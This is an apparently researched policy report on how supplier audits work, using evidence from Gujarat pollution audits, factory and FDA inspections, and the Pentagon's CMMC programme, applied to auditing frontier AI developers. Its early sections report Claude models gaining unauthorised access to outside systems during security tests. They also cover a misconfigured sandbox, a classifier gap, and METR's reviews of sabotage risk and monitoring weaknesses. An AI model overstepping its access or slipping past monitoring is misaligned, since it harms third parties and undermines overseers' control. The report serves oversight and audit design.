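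Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, extends this point into an objection to any auditing for loss-of-control risk, the risk that AI systems escape human control. Cotra, who worked on an outside investigation of a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring this risk and that developers' claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra therefore recommends that outsiders work more like scientists, forming hypotheses, gathering evidence and publishing as much of it as possible so that readers can form their own views.

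This seems right about alignment training. An auditor with a checklist would learn whether the developer followed its own training procedure, but not whether the procedure works. It is less convincing about containment and monitoring, where some of the right settings are obvious and developers have still got them wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. An auditor does not need a theory of alignment to check whether a sealed test environment can reach the internet.

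Anthropic disclosed another fault of this kind in August 2026. One of its classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous content, had a gap that the company did not notice for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The gap led Anthropic to revise its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons.

The security incidents also suggest that outside scrutiny can help before the auditor finds anything. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four incidents. While assembling transcripts to share with an outside evaluator in August, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained the fourth. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, without finding another case as serious. This is only one example,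 and Anthropic made the discovery itself, but preparing for a Nadcap audit may have a similar effect on a plating shop that puts its oven records in order the week before.

### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe what fuller audits might involve for developers of frontier AI, meaning systems no more than a year behind the best. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including internal deployment, information security and how it makes safety decisions. Auditors would have access to staff, model internals, training processes and records of how the company allocates computing power. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess developers, so they have some stake in the idea.

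They grade audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL):

- AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, in which the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. In January 2026 this was the peak of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI.
- AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
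- AAL-3 would take still less on trust and move closer to a full examination of the company's systems, processes and risks.
- AAL-4 would be continuous, and strong enough to rule out material deception by the company.

They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for now, for both technical and organisational reasons. Audits at lower levels can still be useful, even if a developer might deceive the auditor. Aircraft makers find Nadcap audits worth having, although a plating shop that carefully forged its oven charts might fool one.

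### METR at Anthropic

The most detailed public example of a process audit comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. Its publications include five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. METR staff have also looked for weaknesses in the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and found several.

The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), relied mainly on documents and partly on interviews. Anthropic had argued that two of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage leading to catastrophe. METR read the unredacted report and an internal critique of it, and sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. It then graded each claim on its evidence, its reasoning and whether METR agreed with it. An earlier draft raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and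 the published version raised 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them. METR agreed that the risk was low.

This looks a little like closing findings after a factory audit, except that METR had no outside standard to apply, so it judged whether Anthropic's own argument held up.

A year later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked solely from the internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were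 not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

A certificate that recorded only "low risk" would have left out most of this. A buyer should be much less comfortable with a supplier that is safe because its product is still too weak to do great harm, particularly when the supplier is working hard to make it stronger.

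In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced deeper access for outside evaluators. It had begun to give a METR team access like that of its own employees. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and was in early talks with others. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wanted evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

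Boero (2026) writes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that six METR staff have access and that Anthropic cannot veto their reports. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, adds that the staff have company hardware, office space and internal tools. Anthropic may demand redactions only in categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. The weak point, as Neely notes, is that Anthropic decides what falls into the categories.

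Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's largest assessment so far. From 12 August to 29 October, METR evaluators worked inside Anthropic for about as many hours as 2.5 full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews, studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup of about 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

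For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader right than the terms Neely describes. It removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to disclose that this had happened, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check METR's judgement in the way Cotra wants.

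METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used the same access. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models. It is unclear whether METR's work prompted this. A customer's questionnaire would be unlikely to address whether a developer had crossed such a threshold.

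Gyges (2026), writing a month before the October announcement, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people and is too close to the developers, and Anthropic can revoke its authority. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but Gyges objects that those supervisors have a regulator's powers.

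The objection about authority is strong, but it would also apply to Nadcap, whose auditors cannot close a plating shop. Their findings matter because aircraft makers read them and can send their bolts elsewhere for plating. Customers could in principle give METR the same kind of authority, though there is little sign so far that any enterprise customer's orders depend on METR's findings.

### The White House accord

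Other developers may soon have outside auditors too. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point agreement with President Trump. It covers internal controls, staff with the power to enforce them, outside audits and an independent board committee to review progress (Duball, 2026, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The president called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcement.

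The original agreement had no dates, but in early December the companies accepted some, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

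On this timetable, the auditors could arrive a month before the standards. More importantly, the standards are internal, so the auditors may end up checking the companies against rules the companies wrote themselves. Nadcap, by contrast, began with customers agreeing on what a good plating shop does. Even so, having an auditor working under contract inside each of six companies would be a large improvement on a questionnaire, and customers could start asking to see the results.

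### What a customer would need

Suppose a bank wanted to rely on one of these audits when it chose a model.

The bank would first have to check the audit's scope, as a utility does with a NUPIC report. METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models is not evidence of how Anthropic contains them during tests. An audit of the model on sale would not cover unreleased ones. If the bank buys through a cloud platform, it also needs to know whether the audit covered that platform's filters and monitoring or only those on the developer's own service.

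The audit also needs criteria written by someone other than the developer. For containment, these could be short and fairly strict. They could require, for example, that someone outside the testing team confirm before each run that a sealed environment has no route to the internet, and that an alarm sound when a classifier stops working. Nobody can yet define a pass mark for alignment training, so an auditor can only describe what the developer did and give an opinion about it. The bank should take that opinion seriously but not treat it as certification.

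Access to the findings is likely to be the hardest term to get. Aerojet Rocketdyne can read its suppliers' Nadcap reports, but Brundage and colleagues would give full audit reports only to the developer's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators. Other outsiders would get summaries or redacted versions. A bank could ask to send one expert to read the full report on the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement, much as Brundage and colleagues suggest for an auditor's most sensitive evidence. A developer would be more reluctant to offer this to Amazon or Microsoft, which are among the largest buyers of AI models but also build their own. If the bank can't see the findings, it should at least insist that the auditor state whether any redaction affects the conclusions.

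Finally, the audit has to expire. Nadcap accreditation can last two years and a NUPIC audit three, because ovens and pump factories change slowly. METR published its view of Anthropic's 15 July models almost four months later, on 5 November. Brundage and colleagues think a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each finding to come with a list of its assumptions and to lapse when one of them fails. The bank might accept a yearly review of how the developer makes safety decisions but require a fresh check after a new model or a serious incident. It would also need a way to learn of such incidents.

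## Whether supplier audits find the truth and change behaviour

A customer that relies on an audit assumes that the auditor will find and report any problems, and that the supplier will then fix them. Researchers have tested both assumptions, mostly in factories that make textiles, clothes and medical devices. Nobody has run a comparable test on AI developers.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where in 1996 the High Court began requiring heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits each plant three times a year, measures the pollution from its chimneys and drains, and reports to the state's pollution regulator.

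Under the scheme's rules, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. The average price was about $480, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the arrangement for a random half of 473 plants. The changes ran for two years:

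- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The paper calls these backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

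The other plants carried on as before. Towards the end, the team also took backchecks at a sample of them, without warning their auditors.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, and put 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The backchecks found 59% of plants above the limit. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

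The new arrangement cut those false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from a change in the auditors themselves. Some false reporting remained, since smoke readings at treated plants still clustered just below the limit more than the backchecks could explain.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, the treated plants emitted 0.21 standard deviations less than the others, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues think the high readings are genuine.

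Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. This fits how the regulator penalised plants, since the worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator mostly sent letters and citations to plants slightly over the limit, but for plants at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its actions were closure notices or orders to cut off power.

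The trial tested the four changes as a package, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. Accuracy pay may have helped, because reported pollution jumped at the treated plants just when it began. The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the plants or auditors might have learned to collude with the people doing the backchecks. The team tentatively estimates that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300.

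### Who pays, and who comes back

Gujarat's auditors worked for a regulator, but clothing and electronics brands have factories audited against their own codes of conduct, which is closer to supplier qualification. These audits can fail badly. In 2012, a few weeks after auditors certified a factory in Pakistan to a respected labour standard, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits and barred windows.

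Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied 16,795 such audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory with each other, so lasting differences between good and bad factories should not affect the results. An average audit recorded 6.5 violations, and several things moved that number:

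- Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the buyer did.
- They recorded 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before.
- Training helped a little. Seven extra courses for the best-trained team member went with about one more violation.
- All-female teams recorded about 5% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams about 7% more.

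Unannounced visits turned up slightly more than announced ones, but the difference could have been chance.

The 8% gap is smaller than the figure for false reports in Gujarat, but the two measure different things. All the audits in this dataset came from one company, and the buyer usually decided who would pay. The 8% therefore leaves out whatever a supplier gains by shopping around for a lenient firm, which was probably a large part of the reason for false reporting in Gujarat. Short and colleagues also had no backchecks, so they couldn't compare what the auditors wrote down with what was actually wrong in the factories.

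A factory's fourth audit recorded about 2.8 fewer violations than its first. The factories may have improved, or their managers may have learned what auditors look for.

### Do good results predict good products?

Product recalls are a better test of audits than violation counts because neither the auditor nor the factory can easily manipulate them. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) used recalls to check the US Food and Drug Administration's inspections of medical device factories. According to Today's Medical Developments, a trade magazine, the study matched 4,767 inspections to 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants between 2000 and 2006.

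FDA inspection results predicted later medical device recalls, which is encouraging for customers who rely on audits. But the results became unreliable as the same investigator kept returning to a plant. The risk of a recall was 57% higher after an investigator's third visit to a firm, according to Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?*. *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from the study's publisher, INFORMS, estimates that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%. That estimate is a projection from past data in which investigators were not randomly assigned. The factories neither chose nor paid these government inspectors, so familiarity seems to make inspections less reliable even without a financial conflict of interest.

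Some evidence also supports certification. *The Influence of ISO 9000 Certification on Process Compliance* (2015) compares device plants certified under the ISO 9000 family, which includes ISO 9001, with similar uncertified plants. Plants that were certified early did significantly better in government inspections. However, firms that sought certification early may already have been better run, and matching plants on observable features can't fully remove that difference.

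### When more auditing means more hiding

A supplier that fears an audit can fix its problems or get better at concealing them. Plambeck and Taylor model this choice in *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit* and find that more auditing can make a supplier less careful.

A stripped-down version shows how. Let a be the chance of an audit, c the chance that the supplier's care has prevented a violation, h the chance that it can hide one, and V the value of the contract. If the supplier loses the contract whenever an auditor finds a violation, its expected loss is

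L = a(1 − c)(1 − h)V

Each unit of extra care therefore saves the supplier a(1 − h)V. Suppose the buyer doubles the chance of an audit, a, from 20% to 40%, and the supplier responds by putting more effort into concealment, which raises h from 50% to 80%. The return on care drops from 0.10V to 0.08V, so the supplier has less reason to be careful despite the extra audits.

Whether auditing backfires in this way depends on how quickly hiding gets more expensive as the supplier does more of it. A sufficient condition is that the supplier is likely to get away with hiding. When auditing backfires, publishing bad results or fining the supplier for deceit can backfire too. Paying the supplier less can make it more careful, since a less valuable contract gives it less reason to cheat. Plambeck and Taylor suspect that the condition is common, but their evidence is anecdotal.

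*Audit and Remediation Strategies in the Presence of Evasion Capabilities* (Wang, de Véricourt and Sun, 2024) models a supplier that develops a problem at a random time and is the only one who knows about it. The buyer's best policy is usually to audit at unpredictable times and to pay part of the repair cost when the supplier reports the problem. The buyer should never ask an honest supplier to pay more than hiding the problem would cost. The paper cites Levi's, which drops suppliers that conceal a failure but works with those that report one. It also cites the Quaker Pet Group, a Walmart supplier that falsified its order forms when one of its own suppliers would have failed Walmart's inspection.

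AI developers probably meet the condition under which harsh penalties backfire, at least under today's lighter audits, which take a lot on trust. Without falsifying anything, a developer could run an experiment that might look bad outside the audit's scope, or its staff could stop writing down their doubts. A customer that attaches a harsh penalty to a shallow audit may therefore get tidier documents but less careful work. It would do better to insist on deeper access before setting harsh penalties, and to treat incidents the developer reports itself much more gently than those it hides.

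### Three failures

In each of the following cases a check existed and missed the problem, but for different reasons.

In spring 2008 an auditor from the American Institute of Baking visited the Peanut Corporation of America's plant in Blakely, Georgia, and rated its food safety "superior". Within months, salmonella from the company's products was spreading across the United States, in an outbreak that made more than 700 people ill and killed nine. The New York Times reported in 2009 that the company had paid for the audit and knew the date in advance. The auditor had less than a day for the visit, specialised in fresh produce, and did not have to test for salmonella. The company had shipped products after laboratory tests found the bacteria in them.

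Buyers such as Kellogg had relied on the rating. Nestlé had inspected the same plant itself in 2002 and decided not to buy, partly because the plant did not separate raw peanuts well enough from roasted ones. A buyer that knew what to check could therefore find the problem. An AI customer can make Kellogg's mistake by accepting a security auditor's report as evidence about dangerous model behaviour.

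Kobe Steel's customers relied on the company's own tests. In October 2017 the Japanese company admitted that staff had falsified data on the strength and dimensions of aluminium and copper products, and it eventually counted more than 600 affected customers, including car and aircraft makers. The falsification had gone on for decades. Each shipment came with an inspection certificate and the plants held quality certifications, but staff could overwrite the test results, customers seldom repeated the tests, and the metal was usually close enough to the specification that nothing broke.

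A developer's system card is the same kind of evidence, and it is reasonable to want somebody to rerun a sample of its tests even without suspecting fraud. Backchecks like Gujarat's would have been a good remedy at Kobe Steel, where a laboratory could have cheaply measured the strength of a few bars.

The Boeing case is different because the mistake that led to the accident happened in the buyer's factory. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 shortly after take-off from Portland. Nobody died. Spirit AeroSystems had supplied the fuselage with faulty rivets near the plug, and its staff repaired them at Boeing's plant in Renton. Boeing's workers took out the four bolts that held the plug in place and opened it to give them access, then closed it without putting the bolts back.

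Boeing's procedures required a record whenever workers removed a part like the plug, and that record would have triggered an inspection. Nobody made the record, so the plug wasn't inspected. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight. Even the most thorough audit of Spirit's factory would not have found that the bolts were missing, although it might have caught the defective rivets that led to their removal.

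This could easily happen with AI. Suppose a software vendor turns off a filter because it blocks legitimate insurance claims, intends to restore it after a fix, and forgets. The developer's audit would still be accurate, but the insurer's system would be unprotected. The same could happen inside a developer if an engineer disabled a monitor for an experiment without logging the change. Auditors should therefore look for unrecorded changes by comparing the running system with its documentation.

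### Who should pay an AI auditor

AI developers choose most of the organisations that audit them, and pay many of them. In October 2026 a business newsletter, The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026), described a growing commercial industry with OpenAI and Anthropic as the customers. Philanthropy pays for some of the rest. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they assess may start to rubber-stamp, as they say happened in finance before the 2008 crisis. They list several other possible sources of money:

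- Insurers could pay, since they lose money when they misjudge a risk. But an insurer cares about the losses it covers, and the worst external harms could far exceed any policy.
- A regulator could run a funding pool. This is the closest to Gujarat, and it needs a regulator with the authority and staff to do it.
- Enterprise customers in high-stakes or regulated sectors could pay, as utilities do when they audit nuclear suppliers. They would probably get tougher reports, judging by the factory data, but mostly about the products they use.
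- An industry body or an independent organisation could collect a levy from all developers. Even a small levy could pay for many more auditors. At 0.1% of sales, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would contribute $10 million a year. If the developers control the body, though, they still jointly choose their auditors.
- Some combination of these could pay.

Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of them yet, because there is so little evidence on how well they work.

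There is a reasonable case for the present arrangement. Developers create the risk, so it seems fair that they pay for checking it. Participation is mostly voluntary, and a developer will more readily open its systems to an auditor it trusts. Expertise is also scarce. In January 2026 the specialised safety evaluators and government institutes probably employed only a few hundred people on frontier AI. If an auditor spent months learning how one developer works and then moved to another, much of that knowledge would be wasted.

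Reputation may help too, because an evaluator's assessments would be worth little if it became known for going easy on developers. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have better incentives in a market with only a few firms, but point out that even very concentrated audit markets in the United States have not kept reporting reliably honest without oversight.

Auditors' dependence on developers for access may be harder to fix than their dependence on them for fees. METR took no payment for its largest assessment of Anthropic, but it could do the work only because Anthropic gave it access. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators who want to see the next model may feel pressure to avoid findings that would lose them access. Paying fees from a central pool would leave that pressure in place, because even a developer that couldn't fire its auditor could refuse it further access after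 a bad report, unless a contract or law required it to grant access.

### What could be copied from Gujarat

The four changes would not be equally easy to apply to AI:

- Assignment is possible but awkward. With so few qualified auditors, a lottery might send a biosecurity specialist to inspect network controls. An outside body could instead choose from a vetted panel and appoint a team for two or three years. This would be long enough to learn the company's systems, and an end date would limit the familiarity that seems to have weakened device inspections. Nadcap already separates payment from choice, since the plating shop pays for the audit but the programme picks the auditor.
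- A central pool is mostly a matter of agreeing who contributes and who spends the money. Without assignment it would achieve little, because the developer could still pick a lenient auditor and let the pool pay.
- Backchecks look like the best candidate. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the tests, reread a sample of transcripts, or try again to reach the internet from a supposedly sealed environment. As Anthropic's incomplete first search for its security incidents showed, an honest first look isn't always enough. The second team would need the same access as the first, and the developer would have to keep the records.
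- Accuracy pay works only where someone can establish the right answer. A sealed environment either has a route to the internet or it doesn't. If two teams disagree about whether a model's training produced hidden goals, nobody can yet say which deserves the bonus, and paying them to agree would encourage both to give the conventional view.

An individual customer can't impose all this, but it could ask for part of it. For example, a bank could make a contract conditional on a backcheck by people the developer did not select, and on the auditor telling the bank if the backcheck results differ from those of the original audit.

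### From smokestacks to models

The lesson about auditor choice should transfer well to AI, because the people who audit AI developers also need to earn a living and keep their clients. The Gujarat researchers think the same conflict of interest exists in every third-party audit market, though they tested it in only one.

The measurements used in Gujarat are much harder to apply to AI developers. Engineers there measured chimney emissions with a probe and compared the readings with a legal limit. An auditor of an AI developer can make similar checks on questions such as whether a monitor was running on a given day, but there is no instrument for measuring a model's goals and no limit to compare them with. Changing how auditors are paid won't provide either.

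Backchecks are also harder to time for AI. The median backcheck in Gujarat came ten days after the original reading, and the plant was still burning the same fuel. In ten days a developer might have changed the model, its filters and the test environment. Auditors can't remeasure smoke that has blown away, but they could recheck some of an AI developer's earlier work from logs and saved versions. These records help only if the developer can't quietly edit or delete them.

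Sample size is another difference. With 473 plants, researchers could compare two groups to measure the reform's effect. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a similar trial would be almost useless, and anyone adopting these reforms for AI will have to rely largely on evidence from other industries.

The effect of audits on behaviour is the least certain. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cut their pollution because the regulator could have their electricity cut off, but plants slightly over the limit barely changed. Honest reports on AI developers would go mainly to readers who could not impose a comparable penalty. If customers imposed penalties instead, a developer would probably fix the failings that could lose it large contracts and leave most of the others alone.

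## Passing requirements down the supply chain

A buyer's contract binds only the company that signs it, but much of the work that makes a part safe happens two or three companies further up the supply chain. Manufacturers address this with flow-down clauses, which oblige each supplier to impose the buyer's requirements on its own suppliers, who must do the same to theirs. Many AI customers would need something similar, because they buy from an intermediary and have no contract with the developer.

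### From the purchase order to the plating shop

B&B Airparts' *Supplier Quality Requirements Manual* (2024) sets the rules for companies that supply an American maker of aircraft parts. Suppose B&B orders a steel bracket from a machine shop, which sends the bracket out for plating. By accepting the purchase order, the shop also accepts the manual. The manual follows clause 8.4.3 of AS9100, the aerospace quality standard, which lists what a company should require of its suppliers. Among other things, the shop must:

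- tell B&B about products or processes that don't meet the requirements, and get approval for what happens to them
- get B&B's approval before changing its process, its own suppliers or the place of manufacture
- prevent the use of counterfeit parts, and keep its records for a set time
- let B&B, B&B's customer and regulators into the relevant premises and see the records, "at any level of the supply chain"
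- pass the applicable requirements on to its own suppliers.

The last item is the flow-down clause. Without it the plating shop would owe B&B nothing.

AS9100 leaves companies some discretion in applying this list. NSF's *Clarifying AS9100 8.4.3 and Flow Downs to External Providers* includes answers from IAQG, which owns the standard, explaining that a company can decide which items apply to an order, as long as it documents why the others don't. A certified company doesn't have to demand AS9100 certification from its suppliers unless its customer or its own quality system requires it. B&B also allows itself to use a supplier that falls short of its minimum requirements when "business needs" call for it and the customer's rules don't forbid it.

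B&B learns what its suppliers are doing mainly through reports they are required to make. The machine shop must report a move, a change in top management or a change in the status of its quality system within 48 hours. B&B can also visit, usually with at least 48 hours' notice, and it reviews each supplier's performance every quarter. But none of this would quickly reveal that the shop forgot to pass a requirement on to the plater.

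B&B therefore relies less on passing requirements down the chain for the riskiest steps. Its customer approves the firms that may carry out special processes such as plating, and the machine shop has to place its order with one of them.

### Losses along the way

Suppose a requirement has to pass through four handovers, and each company passes it on correctly with probability 0.9. If the handovers are independent, the chance that it arrives intact is

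0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

About a third of the time, the last company in the chain receives a garbled requirement or none at all. For the requirement to arrive intact 95% of the time, each handover would have to succeed nearly 99% of the time. A buyer with ten separate chains like this would have only about a 1.5% chance of the requirement reaching the end of all ten intact.

The 0.9 is only an illustration, and real failures are unlikely to be independent. For example, a vague requirement will confuse everybody who handles it, while a well-known one may reach the last supplier by other routes. But the calculation shows why a buyer gains so much from removing handovers. With two instead of four, the same requirement arrives 81% of the time.

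### The Pentagon's clause

US defence contracting has the best-documented flow-down clause. The Pentagon wants to stop foreign governments from stealing military designs from its suppliers' computers. Its standard clause, *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), applies to contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified defence information. These contractors had until the end of 2017 to implement NIST SP 800-171, a security standard with 110 requirements. They must also report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it, preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days and give investigators access on request.

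The clause helps prevent requirements from being lost as they pass down the supply chain. A contractor must copy it into the relevant subcontracts "without alteration", so nobody has to paraphrase it. The copied text includes this instruction, so subcontractors must do the same in their own relevant subcontracts. A subcontractor that suffers an incident reports it directly to the Pentagon and gives the company above it only the report number. The news therefore doesn't have to pass through several companies that might prefer not to report it.

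According to the Federal Register (2016), the Pentagon does not require the clause in contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf items. A government that copied this exemption would probably exempt a standard AI model that the developer sells unchanged to everyone.

For years, the Pentagon mostly took its contractors' word that they complied. The evidence suggests that many did not:

- In 2019 an audit of nine contractors found many controls missing, including some of the most basic, as Schoemaker (2024), in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recounts.
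- A 2022 review of ten research contractors found all ten in violation, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*.
- In a survey of 300 defence suppliers the same year, 70% claimed to comply on the basis of a self-assessment but only 13% met the minimum, Schoemaker reports.

The two audits were small, and auditors may have picked companies they already had doubts about. Still, a supplier can evidently receive a requirement word for word, sign it, and change little about how it works.

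### Certification, and a pause

The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks compliance with requirements that mostly already existed. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, describes its three levels. At level 1, companies with less sensitive contract information assess themselves every year against 15 requirements. Level 2 covers the 110 requirements, and companies with defence-related sensitive information need an outside assessment every three years. Level 3 adds 24 requirements for the most critical information, and government staff assess compliance.

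The first version of CMMC would have required audits of about 221,000 suppliers. By Schoemaker's account, the Pentagon cut this to about 78,000 after protests, or about 35% of the defence industry. Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025) gives the same share for companies needing a third-party certificate at level 2.

The first of the programme's four yearly phases began on 10 November 2025 with self-assessments. Outside assessments for level 2 were to follow in November 2026 and level 3 assessments in November 2027, and the rules were to cover all relevant contracts from November 2028.

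CSIS reports that the Pentagon estimated a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first outside assessment at level 2, with only about $31,000 going to the assessor. The rest was mostly staff time and paperwork. The estimate left out the cost of securing the company's computers, on the grounds that the company should have done this by 2017. With that cost included, the U.S. Small Business Administration put the total at up to $594,000.

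The programme also had too few assessors, with only 92 approved assessment organisations in late 2025. If 78,000 suppliers needed a certificate every three years, each organisation would have to do about 280 assessments a year. GAO warned that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage. The Pentagon could grant waivers, but frequent waivers would defeat the purpose of the programme.

The large contractors made things worse by passing on stricter requirements than necessary. CSIS describes them demanding level 2 from small subcontractors that had no access to the sensitive information, in case they needed it later. This was predictable, because a contractor would rather annoy a supplier by asking for too much than risk breaking its own contract by asking for too little.

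On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC. The official announcement, the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), attributed the suspension to "prohibitive compliance costs" that were driving innovative companies out of defence work. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) explains that contracting officers had to remove requirements for outside assessments from current solicitations and existing contracts. The original clause and the self-assessments stayed in force.

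The Pentagon then asked industry for comments and received more than 1,100, its chief information officer told DefenseScoop. *CMMC Pause*, a summary of press reports by the security firm Hive Systems, describes complaints about software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty over which information had to be protected. Some respondents also objected to the assessors' fees. Much of the expense thus seems to come from the security itself, or from confusion about where it applies. Dropping the assessor makes it easier for suppliers to skip the requirements but does little to reduce the cost of meeting them.

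*RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's task force set out short- and medium-term steps in late October. Hive Systems lists clearer guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security frameworks and possibly a narrower restart of the second phase. By the end of the month, the Pentagon had approved none of this and had set no new date.

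MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey in which most respondents were still working towards CMMC level 2 certification or already had it. The survey came from Redspin, which sells CMMC assessments, so its respondents are probably keener on certification than the average company.

Self-assessment also has some force, because a company that lies to the US government about its security can face a claim under the False Claims Act. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* mentions recent settlements of $4.6 million by MORSE Corp and $875,000 by Georgia Tech Research Corporation, and says a company can be liable even if nobody broke in. *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026) suggests that the pause may increase this risk for contractors. A private AI customer whose supplier lies to it would have to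 rely on its contract and ordinary law.

### Lessons for buying AI

Schoemaker, an air force officer on a fellowship at CSET, wrote the report to work out what this history means for government purchases of AI. It makes five recommendations:

1. Governments should sort AI systems by risk and set requirements for each category. The American guidance of the time treated a sorting arm on an assembly line much like the seeker on a missile.
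2. They should audit only where the risk justifies the expense.
3. They should train purchasing staff before the rules take effect. The Pentagon made its security standard mandatory by 2017 but did not formally require training for its own staff until 2020.
4. Third-party auditors can do the examining, but a government body should make the final decision. The US programme for approving cloud services already works this way, with fewer complaints than CMMC.
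5. Contracts should require suppliers to report AI incidents and allow agencies to share the reports.

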